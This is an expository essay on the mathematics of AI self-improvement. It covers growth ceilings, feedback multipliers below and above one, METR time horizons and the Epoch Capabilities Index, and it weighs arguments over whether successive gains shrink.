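The logistic equation sets the speed of growth equal to an exponential term, gA, minus a dampening term, gA²/K, which is negligible when A is small. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends this idea to any growth law. If capability would otherwise grow at speed f(A), subtracting a term that starts near zero and rises faster than f makes capability level off where the two are equal. For example, with f(A) = A² and a dampening term of A⁴/1,000,000, capability at first grows as if it would reach infinity at a finite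 date, but it levels off at 1,000. The paper suggests that dampening could arise because the system runs out of room for improvement as it nears some optimum, or because it strains under its own growing size and complexity, which could halt growth well before any optimum.

These causes would probably respond differently to faster research. If the dampening term scales with the growth rate g, as gA²/K does, a larger g makes A approach its ceiling sooner but leaves the ceiling at K. That would fit an optimum that no amount of research can raise. If the dampening has its own coefficient, as in dA/dt = aA − bA², the ceiling is a/b, so doubling a doubles it. In the Gompertz version, dA/dt = aA − bA log A, the ceiling is e^(a/b), so doubling a squares it. *Logistic and θ-logistic models in population dynamics* (2020) derives ceilings from such ratios. A system held back by complexity might therefore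 get further if it improved faster.

There is also a way to see how much stronger a ceiling is than ordinary hindrance. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) describes the slowing of growth by a series of hindering terms and finds that the series for the logistic curve is infinite, as it expects for bounded growth. In the notation used here, the logistic growth rate is g divided by

1 + A/K + (A/K)² + (A/K)³ + …

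If the series has only finitely many terms, the divisor is finite at every level and growth never stops. With only the A/K term, growth is exponential at first and then approaches a straight line. In the example with a start of 100 and K = 1,000, the level passes 1,000 after 32 years with one hindering term, 51 years with ten, 74 years with a hundred and 97 years with a thousand. This time grows with the number of terms as the harmonic series does, so under the full logistic equation the level never reaches 1,000.

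### Reaching a ceiling or approaching it forever

Even when f falls to zero, capability may or may not arrive at the ceiling. That depends on how f behaves just below it. Let x be capability as a fraction of its ceiling, so that the headroom is 1 − x, and take

dx/dt = k(1 − x)^b

The time needed to use up the headroom is the area under 1/(k(1 − x)^b) from the starting level to 1, which is finite when b is below 1 and infinite otherwise. With b = 1, the headroom shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so it never reaches zero. With a larger b, that percentage falls over time. With b = 1/2, the speed falls more gently as the headroom shrinks, so the headroom runs out in a finite time. The logistic and Gompertz curves both behave like b = 1 near their ceilings.

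*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses this factor to represent research that becomes harder as a field nears its limit. Its reference case, which has no AI feedback, sets b to 2, so the solution is x = kt/(1 + kt). To match a survey in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, Burtsev places that milestone at half the ceiling and has x reach it 24 years after 2026, which makes k equal to 1/24 a year. The table keeps this k and changes b.

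| b | Years to 50% of the ceiling | Years to 80% | Years to 99% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14 | 27 | 43 | 48 |
| 1 | 17 | 39 | 111 | never |
| 2 | 24 | 96 | 2,376 | never |

With b = 2, capability takes 72 years to go from 50% to 80% of its ceiling, which matters a great deal to people living through it even though the ceiling exists either way. Burtsev then adds feedback from AI to research, which multiplies the speed by a positive factor. In the strongest scenario, capability reaches 50% after 4.5 years and 80% after 4.95. The ceiling stays the same, because multiplying the speed f by a positive factor doesn't change where it reaches zero. Burtsev chose the feedback strength and the value of b for illustration, without direct measurements of either. In this model the ceiling applies to one research paradigm, and a new architecture or training method could raise it.

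### Inputs that dry up

Progress can also fade because money, electricity or data run short, whatever level capability has reached. In the simplest case, the speed of progress depends only on time, dA/dt = h(t), and the total gain is bounded exactly when the area under h is finite. Suppose a programme starts at level 100 and initially gains 10 points a year. If its inputs decay at a continuous rate of 10% a year and its speed falls with them, h(t) = 10e^(−0.1t), the total gain approaches 100 points and the ceiling is 200. If the speed instead falls as 10/(1 + 0.1t), the level passes 200 after about 17 years and 300 after about 64, and it has no ceiling.

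The decaying programme follows the same curve as the equation dA/dt = 0.1(200 − A), in which the speed falls because the level approaches 200. Both are at 195 after thirty years, and they diverge only if someone changes the inputs. Restoring the original budget in year 30 would carry the programme past 200 within a year, so its levelling off would have been a temporary slowdown. Under the equation, more effort would bring the level to within a point of 200 sooner, but not past it.

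Feedback and inputs usually act together. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, multiply a factor Φ(A), which depends on capability, by a limit h(t) on the rate at which the hardware can process information, set by power, temperature and bandwidth. Separating the two parts gives

area under 1/Φ from A₀ to A(t) ≤ area under h from 0 to t

They use this inequality to rule out infinite capability at a finite date, but it also shows when inputs that dry up put a ceiling on capability. If Φ(A) = A, the logarithm of A/A₀ can be no larger than the total input, so a total of 1.5 limits capability to about 4.5 times its starting level. If Φ(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, a total input of 1 is enough for capability to become infinite, so inputs that dry up guarantee a ceiling only if their total stays below 1.

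Unlike a dwindling supply, a constant cap on power limits the speed of progress but not its total. The area under a constant h grows forever, so with Φ(A) = A the cap still allows exponential growth without end.

### A floor on the generation time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also expects an explosion to reach a limit on speed first, because it doubts that generation times can shrink indefinitely. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, a chain grows linearly if each step adds a fixed number of points and exponentially if each step adds a fixed percentage. In Burtsev's model, extra research effort also speeds up the feedback only up to a limit, which is set by the delay before an improvement leads to better research.

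The paper sketches an explosion that ends, in four phases numbered from 0, which a chain of 10% gains can illustrate:

- In phase 0, humans do the research and each step takes a year, so the level grows by 10% a year.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and each step takes 10% less time than the last. Growth is faster than exponential. If the shortening never stopped, all the remaining steps would fit into ten years and the level would become infinite.
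- In phase 2, the generation time has hit a floor, here one month. This happens after 24 steps and 9.2 years, with the level at about ten times its value at the start of phase 1. From then on the level roughly triples every year. In year 10, when the chain without a floor becomes infinite, this one is at about 23 times that value.
- In phase 3, the level nears a ceiling and the curve flattens into the top of an S. With a logistic ceiling at a million times the level at the start of phase 1, the inflection point would come in about year 19.

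The paper describes the steady percentage gain in phase 2 as quite plausible, but presents the phases as one possible course. A curve fitted to phase 1 alone would give good support for a date of infinite capability, but the fit would fail at the floor, long before the ceiling had any visible effect.

The phases occur in this order only if the ceiling is high. If the ceiling were only five times the starting level, growth would flatten during phase 1, while steps still took at least two months, and the chain would never reach the steady machine-speed growth of phase 2.

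## Feedback in which each improvement causes less than one more

A growth equation gives the speed of progress at each level, but not how much of that speed comes from AI systems improving AI. One way to isolate that part is to count the further improvements that a single improvement causes.

### The chain reaction and its total

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats Good's explosion as a question about returns on investment and starts from the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about in this way. Yudkowsky intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but the arithmetic carries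 over. In what follows, k is the feedback multiplier, the average size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. (It is unrelated to the constant k in the growth equations.)

One improvement causes k more, those cause k², and those cause k³. If k is below 1, the total, including the original improvement, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This is the series behind the ratio test, with k as the fixed ratio between one gain and the next.

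| k | Total | Total after 10 rounds | Rounds needed for 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 | 230 |

The total is bounded whenever k is below 1, but it is very sensitive to k near 1. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. If a forecaster estimates k at 0.9, give or take 0.05, the total could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20. At k = 1, every round adds as much as the last, and there is no bound. After ten rounds, a chain with k = 0.99 has a total of 9.6 and one with k = 1.01 has a total of 10.5. After a hundred rounds, the totals are 63 and 170.

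Yudkowsky also describes a case with k far below 1, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose improvements are so hard to find that w units of mental work return only log(w) units. From 1,000 units, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and further reinvestment changes nothing before the sixth digit. Here k is about 0.001, so feedback adds almost nothing.

Fermi's team raised k by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages. After each of the early pulls, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. A few uranium atoms split without being struck, which gave the pile a steady supply of neutrons, and feedback multiplied that supply by 1/(1 − k). The last pull raised k to 1.0006, and the count then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. Yudkowsky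 notes that without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

The neutron count that levelled off in Chicago corresponds to the number of improvements per year, not to capability, because neutrons disappear and improvements stay. If human researchers make ten improvements a year and each causes 0.5 more, the rate settles at twenty a year, and capability keeps rising at that rate. The total 1/(1 − k) limits what one improvement can lead to. It limits capability only if improvements stop coming from outside the loop.

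### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev builds both the outside supply and the feedback into one equation:

dx/dt = s · f(x) · e^Φ(x(t − τ))

Here x is capability, measured on a logarithmic scale by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The baseline speed s depends on human effort and computing power, and f(x) shrinks as research gets harder. The last factor, the boost from AI, depends on capability at the earlier time t − τ, because an improvement helps researchers only after it has reached a working successor. Burtsev sets the delay τ to half a year.

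Two opposing rates determine what a small rise in x does. The hardening rate σ (sigma) says how strongly the rise slows research by using up the easier discoveries. The realised gain g says how strongly it speeds research up through better AI. Burtsev writes g as χa, where a is the gain if every benefit got through, and χ (chi) is the fraction that survives testing, integration and the training of the next system. The ratio of the two rates is the reproduction number:

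R = χa / σ

For example, one of his scenarios starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. An extra 0.01 of capability makes research 1.5% faster through better AI and 2% slower through harder problems, so R is 0.75.

R is the equivalent of k for a lead over the expected path. If a lucky discovery puts a programme slightly ahead, the lead fades at the rate vσ, where v is the current speed of progress, because research is harder further along. A unit of lead therefore lasts 1/(vσ) on average, and while it lasts it creates new lead at the rate vg, so it creates R = g/σ units in total. The lead and everything that follows from it die out if R is below 1, and the lead grows if R is above 1.

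The speed v cancels out of R, so a larger budget can make progress much faster without changing R, unless it also changes the gain or the hardening. Burtsev therefore regards rapid progress as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvement is amplifying itself. However fast research becomes, a lead can multiply by at most R per delay. With R = 1.06 and a delay of half a year, a lead takes about six years to double.

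### A lead that fades while capability rises

When R is below 1, a disturbance dies out, but capability need not level off. In the simplest case, where g and σ are constant and there is no delay, efficiency A = e^x follows the power law dA/dt = kA^r, with growth exponent r = 1 + g − σ. An R below 1 makes r less than 1, but A still grows without limit.

If σ = 2 and g = 1, then R is 0.5 and the exponent is 0, so efficiency rises in a straight line. A programme that starts with growth of 10% a year reaches ten times its starting level after 90 years. Without feedback the exponent would be −1, and the same climb would take 495 years. If one of two otherwise identical programmes with this feedback starts 10% ahead, its lead shrinks to 1% by the time the other reaches ten times its starting level, because the first is then at 10.1 times that starting level. The efficiency of both programmes eventually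 passes any given level.

Outside inputs that grow can do more. If the baseline speed s rises at a steady rate n, progress settles at the pace where this growth just offsets the net hardening, σ − g, so efficiency grows at the rate

n / (σ − g) = (n / σ) × 1 / (1 − R)

Here the factor from the chain reaction multiplies a growth rate. With n at 10% a year and σ = 2, efficiency grows at 5% a year without feedback, 10% with R = 0.5 and 50% with R = 0.9. Feedback below the threshold can make exponential growth ten times faster, though growth would slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

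### What happens near a finite frontier

A value of R above 1, for its part, doesn't guarantee endless growth. Burtsev's finite-frontier model uses the headroom factor from the previous section, with the limit written as X:

f(x) = (1 − x/X)^b

The hardening rate is then σ = b/(X − x). It doubles by the time capability is halfway to X and is a hundred times its starting value at 99%. As long as the gain g stays finite, R falls towards zero as capability approaches X, so every system that has risen above the threshold drops back below it. This happens when the headroom, X − x, has shrunk to b/g, which is also the inflection point if the delay is negligible.

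The numerical scenarios all use X = 1 and b = 2, start from x = 0 in 2026, and let χ rise from one half towards 1 as capability grows. They differ only in the gain a. Burtsev gives the dates, and the middle two columns of the table follow from his formula for R.

| Gain a | Highest R | Where R exceeds 1 | Years to 50% of X | Years to 80% of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nowhere | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | nowhere | 21.4 | 74.1 |
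| 3 | 1.06 | from 11% to 30% of X | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | from the start to 67% | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | from the start to 87% | 4.5 | 4.95 |

In the second row, R never exceeds 0.18, yet capability reaches 80% of the limit 22 years sooner than without feedback. In the third row, R is barely above 1 for about a fifth of the rise in capability, and capability reaches that level 71 years sooner.

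The dates are illustrations, not estimates, because the way χ rises, the gain and b are all unmeasured. The table shows how the dates change with the gain within the model, but not which row is realistic.

R may not stay below the threshold either, since X can change. In the last scenario, R has fallen to 0.75 when capability reaches 90% of X. If a breakthrough then doubled X and left the gain unchanged, R would jump to about 8. Burtsev expects that a sequence of paradigms could produce several separate bursts. The equation does not specify what X corresponds to in reality.

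### The estimate for present AI systems

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach nearly the same threshold from economic theory. They track algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. Better algorithms make models more capable, which helps to find better algorithms. Their total elasticity is the percentage by which the discovery of improvements speeds up when efficiency rises by 1%, including the effects of this loop and of research getting harder. It is the growth exponent r, except that it may change over time. In Burtsev's terms, it equals 1 + g − σ, so it exceeds 1 exactly when R does.

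Above 1, the growth rate rises even if no outside input grows, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, they describe growth as "fizzling out", but in their mathematics it continues, slower than exponentially.

They also expect "growth spurts", in which the elasticity exceeds 1 for a while and then falls. Suppose training relies on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency only doubles. The feedback loop may be strong while the improvable process still uses much of the computing power, but it weakens as that share shrinks.

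To compare the threshold with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of about 1. The second is the number of points that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. This is about 6.5. The third, the increase in research effort per extra point, is almost unknown, but it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

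Cunningham and colleagues estimate this third number at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they still find the estimate below the threshold. Their numbers give a feedback multiplier, k, of about 0.56, so one improvement would eventually lead to about 2.3 in total, counting the first.

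They add that the effect per point is probably increasing, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole fourfold rise had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, and k over that stretch would be about 1.13. The return to research matters as much. The paper lists estimates of yearly efficiency progress from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. With a tenfold rise and unchanged growth in effort, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the same 9%. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's rapidly rising use of AI for coding suggests, the threshold would rise again.

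Different inputs could therefore reverse the conclusion that the loop is too weak. In a note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

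In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the loop is much weaker and would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would put k between about 0.1 and 0.2, so one improvement would lead to at most 1.25 improvements in total, counting the first. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where models working without help reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. That length changed little over the first seven months of 2026. However, these data cover only unaided work, and AI can strengthen the loop while people still step in.

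The result of a calibration also depends on which feedback loops it includes. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the loop in which more capable AI earns money that buys more computing power, because they expect it to be slower. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include such economic loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, along with loops between research fields. They find that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

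Improvements also pass between laboratories. If each improvement in either of two laboratories causes 0.6 more in the same laboratory and 0.5 more in the other, it causes 1.1 more in total. A laboratory that measured only its own improvements would conclude that they die out. In Burtsev's version with three laboratories that are individually below the threshold but share freely, the first laboratory to reach 80% of X takes 12.6 years, compared with 16.5 years when the laboratories are secretive, even though the sharing laboratories put in 20% less effort.

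Newer evidence suggests that the loop has become stronger. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that share from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had considered growth in computing power and rejected it as the source of the speed-up.

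Even if AI caused all of the speed-up, a doubled pace would not by itself show that the multiplier is above 1. By the formula for steady growth, a multiplier of k = 0.5 doubles the pace, and k = 2/3 triples it. A loop with a multiplier above 1 would also double the pace before speeding it up further.

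## Why a ceiling depends on what is measured

The models so far use a given capability measure A, but whether capability has a ceiling can depend on the measure chosen. Any positive quantity x can be rescaled as x/(1 + x), which rises whenever x rises but never reaches 1. If x starts at 1 and doubles at every step, it grows without limit, while x/(1 + x) goes 0.50, 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and approaches a ceiling of 1. The gains on this second scale shrink, and after enough steps each is close to half of the one before, as in Chalmers's halving example.

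The formula x/(1 + x) converts the odds of an event, x, into its probability, so odds of 4 to 1 become 80%. The odds can grow without limit, but the probability stays below 100%. A percentage test score must likewise level off at or below 100%, however much the system goes on improving.

### Three scales for one chess program

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess as an example. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, with arbitrary constants chosen to match the numbers of an older ranking system. With these constants, doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points.

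Suppose a program doubles its strength with every version and keeps playing an opponent that was once its equal. Leaving draws aside, the results are:

| Version | Odds of winning | Elo lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 120 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 241 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 361 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 482 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,204 | 99.9% |

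The odds of winning grow exponentially, the Elo lead grows linearly, and the probability of winning levels off. According to the paper, some authors describe progress in chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally call it exponential.

### Similar measures

The paper calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Odds and Elo are similar because Elo is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of a quantity grows without bound if the quantity does. The chance of winning is not similar to either, because it cannot exceed 1. Switching between similar measures can turn exponential growth into linear growth, or acceleration into slowing, but it cannot create or remove a ceiling.

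Measuring the level on a logarithmic scale changes how fast the gains shrink. Each gain becomes roughly the original gain divided by the level, which is Abel's recipe for turning a diverging series into a slower one. A level that gains 1/n at step n therefore gains about 1/(n log n) on the logarithmic scale. The growth exponent r also changes. Exponential growth has r = 1, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, which has r = 0. A measured exponent therefore means little unless the forecaster says which scale it was measured on.

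If the chess program's chance of winning levels off at 80%, its odds level off at 4 to 1 and its Elo lead at 241, so all three measures have a ceiling. The measures differ only when the chance of winning approaches 100%, because the odds and the Elo lead then rise without limit. Test scores that flatten near 100% are therefore poor evidence of a ceiling on ability. Scores that flatten at 80% are better evidence if the test is sound, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can also hold scores below 100%.

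### Time between failures

The share of tasks a system gets right, which can't exceed 100%, is more informative here than the mean time between failures that engineers often use to describe machines. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its share of correct answers rises linearly from 90% to 100% over ten years. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten.

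In year ten the system stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind, which is possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

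### How METR builds its time horizon

The best-known curve of AI progress plots models' time horizons, a measure that resembles a time between failures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

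METR first pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The suite has 228 of them, and for 29% an expert's judgement replaces the timings, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then attempts every task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

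log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is the model's ability, and β is how much harder tasks become each time their length doubles. Success is as likely as failure when the right side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

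### The Epoch index and the time horizon

Ho and colleagues, who describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, model a system's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise. If C equals D, the score is 50%. METR's equation has the same form, with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. In both, the logarithm of the odds of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Epoch publishes the ability itself, while METR publishes a time horizon that grows exponentially with ability. If ability rises in a straight line, so does the Epoch index, but the time horizon curves steeply upwards.

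The two graphs may therefore show nearly the same progress on different axes, and several comparisons support this. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A blog post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, reports a figure above 99% for Anthropic's own version of the index, although its author had to read the values off a plot. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's estimates on its logarithmic chart.

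According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. GPT-5 scores 150. If that relation held up to a ceiling of 200, the time horizon would also have a ceiling, ten doublings above GPT-5's, at about 2,300 hours, which is more than a working year. The same progress beyond GPT-5 would therefore raise the index by only a third but the time horizon about a thousandfold.

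Percentage gains on Epoch's index are also arbitrary, because its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a rise of 15%. On the original scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, the same rise is 35% or 46%, depending on the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chalmers's proportionality thesis compares ratios of intelligence, so it has no definite meaning for the index until someone justifies a zero.

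The close match between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it may seem, since both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared METR's horizons, on a logarithmic scale, with the index and found that progress on both sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. An index from WeirdML, a benchmark that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration, though Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data. Still, changing the tasks can alter the apparent course of progress in ways that no change of scale would reverse.

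### How a time horizon could become infinite

The match between the index and the time horizon holds for the tasks in today's suites, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same trend as present ones.

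If difficulty stops rising with length, so that a ten-year task is no harder for AI than a one-year task, a model of finite ability can have an infinite time horizon, because it can succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. If difficulty instead rises without limit as tasks approach some length, the time horizon has a ceiling even if ability grows without limit.

An agent's time horizon could also become infinite through reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work in a task. The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent's horizon is infinite only if it never fails.

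*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The paper objects that success curves cannot show whether the rate falls within each task or whether some tasks are harder than others. If the rate does fall, the horizon is infinite when the failure rate, added up over an endless task, totals less than about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because the agent then completes more than half of its tasks at every length. The paper cites fits for leading models in which the rate falls roughly as t^(−0.1) to t^(−0.4). This is slower than 1/t, so the total is unbounded and the horizon remains finite.

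One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, sees a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. A system that could do any intellectual work that people do would not usually fail at any length of task. But a system with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would not necessarily be that capable. It could still lack creativity, or the ability to learn from few examples or to keep learning after training, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. Other systems might solve much harder problems, or the same ones with far less computing power. The METR author reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

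Even if self-improvement made computation effectively free, AI systems' performance might still level off in fields where no program can check the quality of an answer, because much recent progress has come from training on answers that a program can check.

### Measures that could support a claim of a ceiling

Suppose a task costs one dollar and every step halves the cost. The savings of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on add up to at most a dollar. But the number of tasks per dollar doubles at every step, without limit. The total savings are bounded only because the cost cannot fall below zero. If the cost can never fall below one cent, however, a dollar can never buy more than 100 tasks, and both measures have a ceiling that matters. Burtsev's finite frontier X is a claim of this second kind, because it limits how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks can fall.

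The range of tasks that a system can do is harder to use, because a system can finish a fixed list and an open list depends on who adds to it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) discusses a measure that avoids a list by averaging a system's expected performance over all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can implement exactly. A system could thus improve forever on this measure and still gain less than one point in total. A useful claim about a ceiling would instead name tasks that people or other systems can do but that a given chain of improvements will never reach.

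Research speed bears most directly on self-improvement, since it determines how soon the next system arrives. It can also be measured in an understandable unit, the years of human-only progress that AI brings about in one calendar year. But a ceiling on speed, like a constant cap on power, does not put a ceiling on capability. Forecasters also cannot infer research speed directly from the time horizon. The METR author says that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because people may step in half as often but spend longer each time on more complicated failures. Converting the horizon into research speed would require records of how long researchers spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand.

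### Whether any scale is the right one

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that researchers agree on a natural scale for AI progress, or even that one exists. Progress may be speeding up on one scale but not on another, even if both rank every system in the same order. Ho and colleagues chose the S-shaped link between ability and score partly for simplicity, and a different link could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. On this view, Epoch's aim of making ten points equally impressive anywhere on the index is a convention.

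Hutter thinks some scales are more plausible than others. He imagines a chess program whose intelligence at time t is t, on a scale where perfect play scores 1, so it becomes perfect at t = 1. On the scale 1/(1 − t), its intelligence goes to infinity at the same moment, even though the program has only become perfect at chess. He prefers the first scale because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly better than one at t. But he grants that, among rivals close to the limit, a tiny advantage could decide who survives, as split seconds decide races.

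Cost and time give a firmer basis for a ceiling, because they have natural zeros and their units add up. Two one-hour tasks done in sequence take two hours, whereas two players rated 1,500 do not make one rated 3,000. A claim that no system will ever do a given job for less than a cent, or in less than a second, means the same thing whichever intelligence scale a forecaster prefers. These advantages do not carry over to ability, even when it is measured in hours, as in METR's horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of those hours are not equally hard to gain, and the METR author estimates that different conventions for timing people could change the results by more than a quarter.

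## What could set a ceiling, and how far away it may be

A claim that self-improvement will level off needs an explanation of what would stop it. The problem may have a best possible solution. Computing power, energy or data may run short. Or the current method may reach its limit, while a different method would go further. Progress can flatten in the same way in all three cases, but the first limit is permanent, while money or a new idea may remove the other two.

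### The argument in four premises

The argument that self-improvement will level off, at a level low enough to change a forecast, has four premises. Each one invites an objection:

- Gains shrink from step to step. Chalmers objects that better designers may make larger improvements, not smaller ones.
- Gains shrink fast enough to give a bounded total. Many shrinking gains do not, such as gains of 10%/n.
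- Nothing renews the gains. A new method can bring large gains after the old one has stopped giving any.
- The ceiling is near enough to matter. The chain whose gains shrank by 1% a step had a ceiling 17,000 times above its start, which left room for everything that Good predicted.

Most of the published dispute is about whether gains shrink, although that premise is the easiest to accept and proves the least on its own.

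### The dispute over shrinking gains

Chalmers doubts that a 10% gain in intellectual ability would lead to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% one. He thinks a 10% gain would more likely bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their design ability is relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. He adds that even a limited gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion if it came with a large gain in speed. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

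Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the comparison with Turing covers only one moment. Chalmers needs large returns throughout a long chain of improvements, and one early success doesn't show that they last. The moment also favours Chalmers's case, because in the first years of computing nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines had any design ability, which they would need to continue a chain of designers.

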